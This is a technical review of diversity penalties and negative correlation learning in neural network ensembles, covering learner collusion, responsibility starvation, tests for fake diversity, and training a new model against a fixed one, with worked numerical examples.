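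The obvious remedy, encouraging disagreement only where the ensemble would otherwise be wrong, is hard to apply because nobody knows which new inputs it will get wrong, and a large network may have almost no errors left on the training data. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) discusses a related approach, in which a new model trains more often on the mistakes of earlier ones. When few mistakes remain, the new model is likely to pick up accidental patterns in them. The paper describes how to reward diversity in individual members as, in general, still an open problem.

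Abe and colleagues derived two further predictions from their explanation. The first is that training with squared error should remove the problem, because the networks' outputs then have no upper limit and one member's overestimate can cancel another's underestimate. They trained large WideResNet and DenseNet ensembles on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100 with its 20 broad classes, using squared error instead of cross-entropy. The penalty improved 12 of 16 ensembles, and stronger penalties gave larger improvements. They call these regression ensembles, but the task was still to classify images. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the loss matters, but weaker evidence that large networks would gain from the penalty on ordinary regression problems, where Brown and colleagues saw the benefit fade as networks grew.

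The second prediction is that label smoothing should protect large networks from the penalty if confidence is the cause. Label smoothing makes a classifier less confident by training it towards a probability somewhat below 1 for the true class. Abe and colleagues count the result as support in their main text but are more cautious in the appendix. There they report that a smoothing of 0.1 made the loss of accuracy somewhat smaller, but the trend stayed and they saw no significant change. They suggest trying stronger smoothing.

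The explanation is plausible but not fully established, partly because the large networks in the study are also the ones that make accurate, overconfident predictions, while the small ones do not. Abe and colleagues acknowledge that capacity and accuracy are both associated with confidence, and that they can't yet tell which of them determines whether the penalty will help.

### Diverse members or stronger members

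Diversity doesn't always make the members less accurate. Networks with different architectures can be equally accurate and still make different mistakes. But choosing a network because it's different can mean leaving out a more accurate one.

Abe and colleagues studied the trade-off between members' accuracy and their diversity without using a penalty. They took independently trained networks, covering 31 architectures for CIFAR-10 and 92 for ImageNet, and grouped them into ensembles of four. In 1,477 ensembles, the members had different architectures but similar accuracy. In another 25, all four members had the same architecture. Among ensembles with equally good members, the mixed ones generally had lower loss. But the best ensembles overall consisted of the most accurate networks, even though these made almost the same predictions. This was also true on images that differed from the training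 data, including photographs with added noise.

With decision trees, by contrast, Abe and colleagues found that the best random forests were the most diverse. To locate more precisely where the relationship between diversity and performance changes, they trained classifiers with an adjustable number of random features on handwritten digits. Wider classifiers always gave better ensembles. While the classifiers were too narrow to fit all the training data, greater width also increased diversity. Once they could fit it perfectly, further width reduced diversity, and the ensembles improved because their members did. ResNets of increasing width and depth showed a similar reversal.

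These comparisons fix the number of members but ignore how much computing each one needs. Four large networks need more than four small ones, and Abe and colleagues worry that their conclusion might encourage people to spend more on training. Someone who already has the strongest networks available loses nothing by combining ones with different architectures, and can expect a modest gain.

*Strength-Parity Ensembling with Parameter-Isolated Experts for Multi-Task Affect Recognition* (Bui, Nguyen and Huynh, 2026) turns the same trade-off into a rule for adding one member at a time. A new member should have a low correlation with the current members and be about as accurate as they are. If two unbiased models have mean squared errors of 1 and v, and their errors have correlation ρ, their average has an error of (1 + v + 2ρ√v)/4. This is below 1 only if v + 2ρ√v < 3, so the higher the correlation,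 the more accurate the second model has to be.

| Correlation of the errors | Largest v at which averaging still helps |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 |
| 0.5 | 1.70 |
| 0.9 | 1.11 |
| 0.98 | 1.02 |

If two models' errors are independent, the second can have almost three times the error of the first and still improve the ensemble, but at a correlation of 0.98 its error can be at most 2% higher.

Bui and colleagues found correlations of that size when recognising facial expressions in video. When they fully retrained one pretrained network in different ways, the resulting models' predictions correlated at 0.98. The correlation was 0.91 when they froze the network and trained only a small set of added weights for each version. These are correlations between predictions, not errors, so they can't go directly into the table. The best of the new models raised the ensemble's score for expressions from 0.470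 to 0.498, but with only 50 validation videos, that gain was within the noise. The only significant gain from a new member, from 0.641 to 0.657, came from adding a different one to the ensemble that rates how positive and how intense an emotion is.

*Quantifying Diversity of Thought* (2026) applies similar reasoning to pairs of language models, and shows that a gap in accuracy can make two models look more complementary than they are. Suppose the first model answers 80% of questions correctly and the second 60%, and the second is never right when the first is wrong, so it can't correct any of the first model's errors. The ordinary correlation between their successes is still only 0.61, because it can't reach 1 when the models' accuracies differ. The paper therefore divides the correlation by its highest possible value, which gives 1 in this case. Its formula for the gain from the second model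 also subtracts a term for the gap in accuracy.

### Members that share a network

Several methods save computation by having the members share most of one network, which leaves them little room to differ. *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (2026) examines one such method, in which the members share weights and differ only in how they scale each layer's inputs and outputs. In a test with four members on handwritten digits, their effective weights were almost identical and they behaved much like one model. A penalty therefore has more similarity to reduce here than in an ensemble of separate networks.

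Gillis, Spadon and colleagues (2026), in *Covariance Last-Layer Ensembles*, report such a repair with no loss of accuracy. They froze a trained image classifier and placed 32 small classifiers, called heads, on the features it extracts. Each head turns the features into a short list of numbers, called an embedding, and then turns the embedding into class scores. The penalty pushes the covariance between every pair of numbers, whether in the same embedding or in different ones, towards zero over a batch of images. It uses neither the labels nor the ensemble's average, so it is related to negative correlation learning but is not the same method.

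They were mainly interested in uncertainty. One measure was the calibration error, the typical gap between confidence and accuracy. The other was how well disagreement among the heads separates familiar images from unfamiliar ones, scored as the chance that a random unfamiliar image produces more disagreement than a random familiar one. Guessing would score 0.5. The table compares the same heads with and without the penalty, on two frozen networks that classify about 95% of CIFAR-10 images correctly.

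| | ResNet-18, no penalty | ResNet-18, penalty | WideResNet, no penalty | WideResNet, penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting similar photographs of other classes | 0.725 | 0.858 | 0.870 | 0.881 |
| Detecting very different images | 0.758 | 0.912 | 0.899 | 0.946 |
| Calibration error | 0.047 | 0.008 | 0.032 | 0.034 |

Detection improved on both networks. Calibration improved greatly on one and hardly changed on the other. But on ResNet-18, a penalty eight times as strong reduced the two detection scores to 0.765 and 0.833 and raised the calibration error to as much as 0.206.

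The penalty's effect on detecting unfamiliar images also depended on the features. On a weaker network with an accuracy of about 81%, Gillis and colleagues compared ten penalised heads with ten whose weights they had made dissimilar. The penalty again produced far more disagreement and reduced the calibration error from 0.135 to 0.090, but detection scores fell from 0.644 to 0.591 on similar photographs and from 0.679 to 0.605 on very different images. The extra disagreement evidently had little to do with whether an image was unfamiliar. Even on ResNet-18, a simple method that measures the distance to the nearest training examples scored 0.887 and 0.934, better than the penalised heads.

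The unchanged accuracy doesn't contradict the findings of Abe and colleagues, who trained whole networks, penalised agreement between the final probabilities, and explicitly excluded methods that act on internal features. Gillis and colleagues' penalty could not damage the frozen features, which carry most of what the classifier has learned. Freezing the features also prevents the heads from learning anything that the features omit.

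A penalty can severely impair learning when the shared network itself has to train under it. *Virtual neural networks* (2026), which trains many overlapping members inside one network, reports that adding a diversity term to the loss stopped the model from learning and left accuracy at the level of random guessing. The paper's explanation is that the term kept some members from giving the correct answer. A penalty that was too strong would have the same effect, so the failure is not evidence against a milder one.

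No replication on the scale of Abe and colleagues' study appears to have followed by late 2026. Their review of earlier methods suggests that large networks might still gain accuracy if their members are made to disagree on extra data rather than on the training data. Methods that encouraged disagreement on the training data mostly gave no improvement over standard ensembles, or improvements of less than two percentage points. Methods that used an additional data set to create diversity had better results. One raised accuracy by about two points, and another by about one point on five of six data sets and by more on the sixth. If the members have to disagree only on the extra inputs, they can all still learn the right answers on the training data without the penalty spoiling their confident predictions.

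## Can members fake their diversity?

When the members of an ensemble train jointly, their outputs can shift in opposite directions so that the shifts cancel in the average. This raises the measured diversity without changing the ensemble's predictions. Jeffares and colleagues call this learner collusion and blame it for the poor results of joint training.

### Shifts that cancel

Suppose two members both return 10. One then moves to 7 and the other to 13. Their average is still 10, but each member is now 3 away from it, so the ambiguity has risen from 0 to 9 without either member learning anything. If the target is 10, the members' average squared error has also risen from 0 to 9, and the ensemble's error is still 0.

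The shared loss equals the ensemble error plus (1 − λ) times the ambiguity. At λ = 1 the shift leaves this loss unchanged, so joint training neither favours nor discourages it. Jeffares and colleagues make a stronger claim, describing diversity as a second objective that members can easily inflate, but their derivation supports the weaker one. If both members start from a shared prediction of 9 and the target is 10, any two offsets that average 1 minimise the joint loss, whether they are +1 and +1 or −5 and +7.

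Constant offsets also cancel on new inputs, so they can't harm the ensemble by themselves. Jeffares and colleagues worry that the members may all make the same prediction apart from their offsets. Averaging them then removes no variance, and the ensemble overfits as one large model would. The offsets may also vary with the input and cancel only on the training examples. If they are +3 and −3 in training but +4 and −2 on a new input, they shift the ensemble's output by 1.

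### The evidence for collusion

Jeffares and colleagues first compared independent and joint training on ImageNet, using ensembles that averaged their members' probabilities. These are three of the eight architectures they tried.

| Members | Accuracy, independent training | Accuracy, joint training |
|---|---|---|
| 5 ResNet-18 | 68.10% | 62.74% |
| 3 ResNet-34 | 73.11% | 68.91% |
| 5 SqueezeNet | 56.25% | 42.69% |

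Independent training did better than joint training with all eight, by 4.2 to 13.6 percentage points. The results have no error margins, but gaps this large and consistent are unlikely to be chance. The results don't show why joint training did worse.

Jeffares and colleagues looked for collusion itself in regression on four tabular data sets, about chemicals, weather, Facebook posts and abalone. They trained ensembles of 5 to 20 small networks at values of λ from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, ten times each. On test data, diversity stayed fairly low for most values of λ and rose sharply as λ approached 1, often far above the ensemble's squared error. They connect this rise to the adjusted targets described earlier, which move very far from the real ones near λ = 1.

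Next they subtracted each member's constant offset from all of its predictions. The offset is the member's average output over the data minus the ensemble's average output. The offsets sum to zero, so the ensemble's predictions don't change. In the example, the offsets are −3 and +3, and subtracting them returns both members to 10. On the real data, this typically removed about half of the diversity at λ = 1. The other half could be genuine or could come from offsets that vary with the input.

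They also removed 20%, 40% or 60% of the members at random and measured the error of the rest. Near λ = 1 the error jumped, while at lower values it hardly changed. This looks like separate evidence that the members had come to depend on each other, but for squared error it follows from the high diversity. If k of M members remain, the expected error rises by exactly

ambiguity × (M − k)/(k(M − 1))

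because the average of a random subset scatters around the full average by that amount. Removing two of five members adds a sixth of the ambiguity to the error, whether the diversity is real or fake. What matters is how large the increase is relative to the ensemble's original error.

Excessive diversity didn't always hurt, and on the Facebook data it barely changed the ensemble's test error. Jeffares and colleagues suggest that a single input variable carried almost all the useful information there, so the ensemble had little to gain from real diversity or to lose from fake diversity.

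Finally, they trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 for 100 passes over the data and tracked the gap between training and test loss, which became much wider under joint training. Diversity rose early in joint training, and the members' individual losses fell only later. The jointly trained ensembles also learned the training data more slowly, but that alone would narrow the gap, so the wider gap must come from their higher test loss.

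Joint training also gave the lowest test accuracy when they varied λ on these two data sets. The same happened with ten members instead of five, with averaged scores instead of averaged probabilities, and with another architecture on photographs of house numbers. The individual members also performed poorly.

### Members that dominate and members that starve

One earlier explanation for the failure of joint training was that the softmax distorts averaged scores. Another was that all members receive the same gradient when their scores are averaged. Jeffares and colleagues point out that joint training also fails when probabilities are averaged, although each member then receives its own gradient.

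Webb, Reynolds and colleagues gave a third account in *To Ensemble or Not Ensemble* (2020). According to Jeffares and colleagues, Webb and colleagues found that the members of a jointly trained ensemble had very different test accuracies, and called this model dominance. Jeffares and colleagues regard model dominance as a symptom of collusion.

The two accounts are compatible, because the joint loss restricts only the average. Suppose a good single model outputs g(x). Two members can produce the same average by returning g(x) − 3 and g(x) + 3, whose offsets cancel, or by returning 2g(x) and 0, in which case the first member alone determines the average. If g is a classifier's score for "yes" against "no", doubling it leaves every answer unchanged, so the dominant member is as accurate as g while the other has learned nothing. Dominance therefore explains why accuracy is so uneven across members,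 and cancelling offsets explain why diversity can far exceed the ensemble's error.

In *Improving the Optimisation Landscape for Particle Mixtures*, Lin, Frazier and colleagues (2026) use the term "responsibility starvation" for a problem in which a member of an ensemble that averages probabilities can stop learning. Under joint training, each example's effect on a member is proportional to that member's share of the total probability given to the true class. If two members give that class probabilities of 0.98 and 0.02, the second member's share is 2%. Independent training would correct its log odds with a gradient of size 0.98, but joint training reduces this to 0.04. This is an extreme case of the weakened correction described in the previous section.

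A λ slightly below 1 prevents it. At λ = 0.9, the gradient in this example is 0.13, more than three times its value under joint training. In general, a member's weight on an example can't fall below (1 − λ)/M, however small its share.

Lin and colleagues tested this on an artificial problem with two input variables. For half of the inputs the label was fixed, and for the other half it was a coin toss. No single logistic regression could fit both halves, but an average of two types could. They ran eight-member ensembles 24 times, from three kinds of starting point. Under joint training, 14 runs were stuck in a poor solution at the first check, and 9 were still stuck after five times as much training. At λ = 0.99, all 24 runs found the right solution quickly.

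The joint runs that succeeded had a lower held-out loss, 0.362 compared with 0.376 at λ = 0.99. The joint loss therefore had a good minimum, but training often failed to reach it. In ensembles of 32 members, a λ of 0.9 or below gave losses of 0.425 or more, worse than joint training on average, so the useful range of λ was narrow.

They also added eight small sets of weights to each of four language models and trained them as an ensemble. On one model, a member of the jointly trained ensemble had less than 1% of the total probability on 75% of the test questions, when an equal share would be 12.5%. The ensemble's held-out loss was lower at λ = 0.9 than under joint training on all four models, and clearly lower on three. On another of the four models, joint training also had the highest loss on the training data of the six settings they compared. That suggests that optimisation failed, whereas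 collusion is supposed to allow a good fit to the training data but poor generalisation.

Neither starvation nor collusion explains all the evidence. Starvation can't occur in a regression ensemble trained on the squared error of its average, because every member receives the same gradient at λ = 1. It also can't explain the sharp rise in diversity on the tabular data or the failures with averaged scores. Collusion doesn't explain why joint training would fit the training data worse. Both mechanisms may have contributed in Jeffares and colleagues' image experiments, where joint training fit the data more slowly and did worse on new images.

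Joint training can also succeed. *Logit Averaging During Training Sets a New State of the Art* reports brain-decoding experiments in which one network scored 10 or 100 recordings of the same speech sound, word or imagined digit and trained on the average score. This beat the other ways of combining recordings in six of seven settings. With 100 recordings of a speech sound, the average accuracy per class was 64.1%, compared with 11.3% when the network trained on single recordings and its probabilities were averaged afterwards. The paper concludes that the joint objective does not inherently cause collusion, and suggests that the cause lies in deep ensembles or the problems they were tested on.

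But the recordings all pass through the same network, so none of them has its own weights to store a fixed offset of −3 or +3. This makes the simplest form of collusion impossible. The comparison also changed from averaged probabilities to averaged scores, so joint training may not fully explain the result. *On Joint Regularization and Calibration in Deep Ensembles* (2025) makes the more cautious claim that joint training leads to collusion in some cases.

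### Attempted remedies

The simplest remedy is a λ between 0 and 1. Jeffares and colleagues found that ensembles of five and ten small convolutional networks had their lowest test loss at intermediate values. This agrees with the benefit other studies found for small networks, and Lin and colleagues' results suggest that setting λ even slightly below 1 can help. But for large classifiers, Jeffares and colleagues still favour independent training.

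Removing the offsets after training leaves the ensemble's predictions unchanged, so it doesn't make the ensemble more accurate. If the offsets were artificial, removing them does make the members more accurate on average, which matters to anyone who wants to use a member alone.

Jeffares and colleagues also tried to prevent collusion by leaving out random members in each training step. If the target is 10 and two members return 7 and 13, leaving out either one results in an error of 3, so the offsets increase the loss even on the training data. They trained five ResNet-18 networks jointly on CIFAR-10 and left out one, two or three of them at a time.

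Diversity fell, although Jeffares and colleagues had to leave out a large share of the members. The ensemble didn't improve, because its members became weaker. Jeffares and colleagues attribute the weakness to each member seeing less data, and call the method exactly equivalent to bootstrap resampling, which is known to harm deep ensembles. The two aren't exactly equivalent, because a bootstrap sample withholds the same examples throughout training, while here a member misses different examples on each pass and eventually sees nearly all of them.

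For squared error, the formula for removing members shows that training on random subsets of k of the M members adds (M − k)/(k(M − 1)) times the ambiguity to the joint loss, which is the same as lowering λ. Leaving out one of five members corresponds to λ = 0.94, two to λ = 0.83 and three to λ = 0.63. The experiment used cross-entropy, so these values are only a guide, but they suggest that this remedy is largely a noisier version of the first.

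### Negative correlation learning in language models

A language model gives a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. With thousands of tokens to choose from, members can differ in many ways that don't help the ensemble. Suppose two members both give the correct token a probability of 0.4, but each puts the remaining 0.6 on a different wrong token. The Jensen–Shannon divergence between them is 0.42, out of a maximum of 0.69. But the ensemble still gives the correct token 0.4, so its loss is the same as each member's and the exact diversity is zero.

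*From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* tried negative correlation learning on such models. Each ensemble had six Transformers, the usual architecture for language models, trained on simple stories. The thesis trained them one after another, citing the failures of joint training. At each step, the method averaged the new model's probabilities with those of one randomly chosen earlier model. It then rewarded a low loss for this average and a large distance between the average and the new model.

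The training objective combines this reward with the ensemble's loss, so using the exact diversity would be equivalent to setting λ above 1, where the loss has no minimum. The thesis used bounded distances, which avoid that problem but still favour disagreement more than joint training does. It tuned the reward's strength from 0.01 to 10, then tested the ensembles on Simple English Wikipedia, which has similar vocabulary but different topics.

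| Measure of distance in the reward | Cross-entropy on Wikipedia |
|---|---|
| None, only random differences | 7.68 ± 0.02 |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence | 7.69 ± 0.02 |
| Squared difference between all probabilities | 7.69 ± 0.01 |
| Difference in the correct token's probability only | 7.66 ± 0.02 |

None of the differences is significant. The thesis suggests that the models may have found degenerate solutions in the high-dimensional output, so it also tests the version in the last row, which ignores how probability is spread over the wrong tokens. This removes the loophole in the example above, but the difference was still not significant. Fake diversity therefore can't be the whole explanation, and the thesis doesn't measure how much of it there was. It also points out that the reward encourages disagreement when the answer is already right.

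The same thesis has better evidence of fake diversity for a different penalty, which discourages similarity between the models' internal representations. In image classifiers, this penalty improved accuracy on a new task from 29.8% to 35.7%. In language models, it made the representations dissimilar but gave no improvement. The gradients of the prediction loss remained about as similar as in ordinary ensembles, so the thesis concludes that the models satisfied the penalty without really changing their predictions.

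### Telling real diversity from fake

Offset removal and member dropout are useful tests, but each needs a baseline. For example, a single network might have a squared error of 1 on held-out data and outputs with a mean of 0 and a mean square of 9. The table compares a pair of such networks with two pairs that only appear diverse.

| Pair of members | Ensemble error | Ambiguity | Ambiguity without offsets | Error with one member removed |
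|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two networks with uncorrelated errors | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| One network's output, shifted by −3 and +3 | 1 | 9 | 0 | 10 |
| One network's output doubled, and a constant 0 | 1 | 9 | 9 | 10 |

The two fake pairs have 18 times the ambiguity of the real pair, but their ensembles are no better than a single network. Offset removal can identify the shifted pair but not the dominant member. Comparing the members' individual accuracy on held-out data can identify the dominant member. Offset removal can also delete real differences, because members of different types may have opposite biases that usefully cancel. The share it removes is therefore most informative when compared with the share it removes from an independently trained ensemble.

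Member dropout exposes both fake pairs. If members' errors don't tend to cancel, reducing an ensemble from M members to k multiplies its expected squared error by at most M/k. For a pair reduced to one member, that limit is 2. The real pair's error doubles, while the fake pairs' error grows by a factor of 10. An increase larger than M/k means that the ensemble's accuracy depends on its members' errors cancelling, although it doesn't prove that the ensemble is bad.

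For classifiers, the third test is to count how often two members are wrong on the same held-out inputs. This count can be badly misleading if the offsets remain. Suppose a network estimates a quantity to decide whether it exceeds 10, and its decision is wrong on 100 of 1,000 inputs. One colluding member subtracts 3 from the network's estimate, and the other adds 3. On 400 inputs the original estimate lies between 7 and 13, so the first member answers no and the second yes. If the right answer is yes on half of these, each member is wrong on 200. On the other 600 inputs, both members give the original network's answer and share its errors, say 40.

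With their offsets, the two members are each wrong on 240 inputs but both wrong on only 40. Independent errors would coincide on about 58, so the members seem to complement each other unusually well. Without the offsets, they are wrong on the same 100 inputs. A check for diversity should therefore recount the overlap after removing the offsets, and compare the ensemble's accuracy with that of an independently trained ensemble of the same size.

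## What changes when one of the models is already trained and fixed?

If one model of a pair is fixed, negative correlation learning trains the other to make the opposite errors. Under squared error, this makes the second model worse than it could be on its own but improves the average of the two models' predictions. The improvement carries over to new inputs only if the training data show the fixed model's errors and those errors follow a pattern the second model can learn.

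### The best output for the model that learns

Call the fixed model f₁ and the model that learns f₂. The published derivations in the earlier sections let every member change, so the one below is our own. It starts from Liu and Yao's gradient for f₂:

(f₂ − t) − λ(f₂ − f̄)

The average is f̄ = (f₁ + f₂)/2, so f₂ − f̄ is half the difference between the two outputs, which is also half the difference between their errors. Substituting this and setting the gradient to zero gives

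(1 − λ/2)(f₂ − t) + (λ/2)(f₁ − t) = 0

f₂ − t = −[λ/(2 − λ)](f₁ − t)

The best f₂ therefore lies on the other side of the target from f₁, at a distance that depends on λ. For example, if the fixed model f₁ returns 12 and the target is 10, the best f₂ is below 10.

| λ | Best f₂ | Squared error of f₂ | Average of the two | Squared error of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 11 | 1 |
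| 0.5 | 9.33 | 0.44 | 10.67 | 0.44 |
| 1 | 8 | 4 | 10 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 4 | 36 | 8 | 4 |
| 1.9 | −28 | 1,444 | −8 | 324 |

With independent training, f₂ learns the right answer, but the average is still 1 too high because f₁, which is 2 too high, makes up half of it. At λ = 1, f₂ learns to be 2 too low, so the average is exactly right, but f₂ on its own is no more accurate than f₁.

Fixing one model also removes the freedom that makes learner collusion possible. If f₁ stays at 12, only f₂ = 8 minimises the loss at λ = 1, and f₂'s error of −2 offsets a real error in f₁ rather than an arbitrary shift.

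The gradient also equals (1 − λ/2)(f₂ − t*), where t* is the best output just derived. Training with the penalty is therefore the same as ordinary training on changed targets, with a smaller step. These targets are fixed here, whereas in joint training they change with the ensemble's output. A developer can run the fixed model over the training data once, compute t* for each example, and train f₂ with standard software.

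If only the average matters, it is simpler to train a second model to predict the fixed model's error and subtract that prediction from the fixed model's output, as some forms of boosting do. Suppose f₁ overestimates every house price by 2. The correction model has to learn only the number 2, whereas f₂ has to learn to predict house prices and then make every prediction 2 too low. Negative correlation learning is more attractive if f₂ must give a complete answer itself.

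### Runaway begins at 2

When both members are being trained, their outputs can diverge without limit for any λ above 1, because they can move apart without changing their average. When f₁ is fixed, the average shifts as f₂ moves away, and the ensemble's error grows.

If f₂ rises by 1, its gradient rises by 1 − λ/2. This is positive when λ is below 2, so the loss curves upwards and has a minimum. At exactly λ = 2, the gradient is f₁ − t whatever f₂ is. In the example this is 2, so every step lowers f₂ by the same amount and training never converges. When λ is above 2, f₂ moves away from the point where the gradient is zero, and it moves faster the further it gets.

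This is the limit M/(M − 1) that Brown and colleagues derived, with M = 2. Their calculation changed one member and held the others fixed, so the limit is exact for a pair with one fixed member.

Above λ = 1, f₂ overcorrects, even if training is stable. Above about 1.33, the average is worse than if f₂ had trained independently, and at λ = 1.5 in the table, it is as wrong as the fixed model alone. The sensible range for λ is still 0 to 1.

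### Rosen's penalty

Bruce Rosen's 1996 method appears to be the closest ancestor of the fixed-model case. Rosen trained networks one after another and penalised each new network for sharing the errors of its finished predecessors. As Brown and colleagues write it, the loss of network i is

½(f_i − t)² + λ(f_i − t) × Σ_{j<i} (f_j − t)

The penalty is positive if the new network errs in the same direction as its predecessors' summed errors, and negative if it errs in the opposite direction. For the second network, the gradient is (f₂ − t) + λ(f₁ − t), which is zero when

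f₂ − t = −λ(f₁ − t)

With f₁ = 12 and t = 10, the best f₂ in Rosen's method is 9 at λ = 0.5 and 8 at λ = 1. Negative correlation learning gives the same f₂ as Rosen's method at λ = 0 and λ = 1. In between, a strength of λ in negative correlation learning is equivalent to λ/(2 − λ) in Rosen's method, so 0.5 corresponds to one third.

With Rosen's penalty, the loss has a minimum at every λ, because the penalty grows linearly with f₂'s error while the squared error grows quadratically. At λ = 3 the minimum is at f₂ = 4, the same poor result that λ = 1.5 gives in the table above.

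By the same formula, continuing the sequence at λ = 0.5 gives outputs of 12, 9, 9.5 and 9.75 if every network reaches its minimum. Each new network corrects half of the summed error of those before it, and the average of the four is 10.06.

*Ensemble Methods for Multilayer Feedforward* (Hernández-Espinosa, Fernández-Redondo and Ortiz-Gómez) describes Rosen's penalty differently, as involving only the new network and the one immediately before it. Under this description, the third output would be 10.5 instead of 9.5. The two descriptions are the same when there are only two networks.

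They compared the method with networks that differed only in their random starting weights, on nine small classification problems with ten repetitions each. With nine networks, Rosen's penalty changed accuracy by between −0.8 and +1.5 percentage points. With three networks, the changes ranged from −0.5 to +1.0 points on eight of the problems. On the ninth, which concerns faults in printing cylinders, they report a gain of 13 points. This is probably due to a misprint, because the accuracy used to calculate it, 86.6 ± 0.7%, is also the method's result for a credit-approval problem in the same table, and with nine networks the penalty gave no gain on the printing problem. They don't report how accurate the penalised networks were individually.

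*Negative Correlation in Incremental Learning* (Minku, Inoue and Yao, 2007) later extended negative correlation learning to data that arrive in stages.

### A fixed model with no training errors

The penalty can only act on errors the fixed model makes on the data used to train f₂. Suppose the fixed model has nearly memorised its training data, so that it is typically off by 0.01 there but by 2 on new inputs. If f₂ trains on the same data at λ = 1, the penalty shifts its targets by only 0.01, and f₂ turns out practically the same as if it had been trained independently. If the fixed model's training error is exactly zero, t* equals t and the penalty only makes the steps smaller.

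Abdullayev, Devanne and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem in practice in *Enhancing Time Series Classification with Diversity-Driven Neural Network Ensembles*. They considered making each new classifier concentrate on examples that earlier ones got wrong or were unsure about. But their base network reached 100% training accuracy on most of the 128 data sets in a standard archive, which left few such examples, so they used a penalty on the networks' internal features instead.

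The direct remedy is to collect the fixed model's errors on held-out data, meaning labelled examples it did not train on. A model that is right on 95% of new inputs makes about 500 errors on 10,000 held-out examples. That may be enough to learn a common type of mistake but not a rare one. Testing the pair requires another set of examples, because f₂ can memorise the held-out errors just as f₁ memorised its training data. If the fixed model's supplier doesn't disclose the training data, it can be hard to find examples that are certainly held out.

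### Errors that f₂ can predict

Held-out errors solve only part of the problem, because the target is unknown for a new input. f₂ must predict from the input alone which way the fixed model is likely to err. It can learn that f₁ overestimates the price of old houses, for example, but not errors that have no visible connection to the input.

For example, suppose the fixed model's error on new inputs is the sum of three unrelated parts: a pattern that f₂ can learn, with a mean square of 3; quirks of f₁ that are too irregular for f₂ to learn, with a mean square of 1; and noise in the targets, also with a mean square of 1. The fixed model's mean squared error is then 5. If f₂ learns everything except the quirks and the noise, the pair performs as follows.

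| λ | Error of f₂ | Covariance of the two errors | Error of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1 | 2.00 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 0 | 1.58 |
| 1 | 4.00 | −2 | 1.25 |

At λ = 1 the learnable pattern cancels completely. The average still contains half of each quirk, which adds 0.25, and all of the noise, which adds 1. Noise affects both models in the same way. If a house happens to sell for more than anyone could have predicted, both predictions are too low. The errors are therefore positively correlated without the penalty, and a moderate penalty only reduces that correlation to zero.

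An independently trained f₂ has an error of 1, lower than the average at any λ in the table. If f₂ could learn the target this well, replacing the fixed model would be better than training a partner for it.

The pair is worthwhile if f₂ has weaknesses of its own. Suppose f₂ also makes unrelated errors with a mean square of 1. Alone and without the penalty, its error is now 2. Averaging the two models divides the mean square of these extra errors by four, so the average has an error of 2.25 at λ = 0 and 1.5 at λ = 1. In this case the pair is better than f₂ alone only because of the penalty. The calculation assumes that f₂ learns the changed targets as easily as the real ones, which may not be true if the fixed model's errors are complicated.

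### Classifiers don't learn opposite errors

The mirrored error is specific to losses like squared error, where an overestimate can cancel an underestimate. If the fixed classifier gives the true class a probability of 0.6, f₂ can't compensate by returning 1.4. Its best output is 1, and for λ from 0 to 1 the exact penalty for cross-entropy doesn't push it away from that. The same is true in an ensemble whose members all learn.

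The penalty instead changes how much each example affects f₂'s training. Suppose the pair averages probabilities, λ is 1, and f₂ currently gives the true class a probability of 0.5. If the fixed model gives that class 0.99, the gradient on f₂'s log odds has a size of 0.34. If the fixed model gives it 0.01, the size is 0.98. Independent training would give 0.5 in both cases. This resembles boosting, which gives more weight to examples that an earlier model got wrong, and the effect likewise weakens when the fixed model makes few training errors.

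The limit on λ is also different. With averaged probabilities, the fixed model's contribution keeps the ensemble's loss finite even as f₂'s probability for the true class approaches zero, while f₂'s own loss grows without bound. For any λ above 1, that growth lowers the shared loss, so runaway still begins at λ = 1.

### Training against frozen networks

Most published methods for training new networks against frozen ones use variants of the penalty, and the papers rarely report the new network's accuracy on its own.

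In *Eliminating Multicollinearity Issues in Neural Network Ensembles*, Lagari, Tsoukalas and colleagues (2021) freeze the combination of all earlier networks and train the next one on its mean squared error plus a penalty on the average product of its errors and the combination's errors. The penalty applies only if this average is positive. A perfect new network would therefore incur no penalty, whereas negative correlation learning would push it away from the target.

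They then choose the combination weights that give the lowest training error with the new network included. If the new network's best weight is too small, they double the penalty strength and train again, up to ten times before discarding the network.

They tested the method on the function x sin(x²), which oscillates faster as x moves away from zero. The table shows the effect of adding a second network to the first, over a narrow and a wide range of x.

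| | Range −4 to 4 | Range −6 to 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Training error of the frozen network | 0.453 | 2.87 |
| Training error of the new network alone | 0.851 | 12.93 |
| Weight of the new network | 0.35 | 0.14 |
| Training error of the pair | 0.295 | 2.61 |
| Test error, frozen network → pair | 0.330 → 0.220 | 2.73 → 2.63 |

In the narrow range, the new network's error is almost twice the frozen one's, yet the pair's test error is a third lower. The reported errors and weights imply that the two networks' training errors were almost exactly uncorrelated, which is the point where this penalty stops having an effect.

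In the wide range, the new network overfitted badly and the pair improved by only about 4% on test data. A plain average would have had a training error of about 4.4, much worse than the frozen network alone. So when the new model is much weaker than the fixed one, choosing the weights matters as much as making the errors different.

These results don't show how much of the new networks' error the penalty caused. The networks in each pair differed in size and in type of hidden unit, and Lagari and colleagues did not train the same networks without the penalty. The narrow-range test also had only 38 training points and no noise.

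*Efficient Diversity-Driven Ensemble for Deep Neural Networks* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2021) compares image classification with and without the penalty. Its method, EDDE, trains each new network on its cross-entropy minus λ times the distance between its probabilities and those of the frozen ensemble. EDDE also copies the lower layers of the previous network to save training time and gives more weight to misclassified examples. On CIFAR-100, with a 32-layer ResNet, the ensemble's accuracy varied with λ as follows.

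| λ | Ensemble accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0 | 73.86% |
| 0.1 | 74.38% |
| 0.3 | 74.13% |
| 0.5 | 73.72% |
| 1 | 72.47% |

At λ = 0.1 the networks averaged 67.91% accuracy, compared with 67.97% without the penalty, while the ensemble gained half a point. The average includes the first network, which trained without a penalty, so the later networks lost slightly more than 0.06 points on average. The results have no error margins, and the ensemble's gain could be partly chance.

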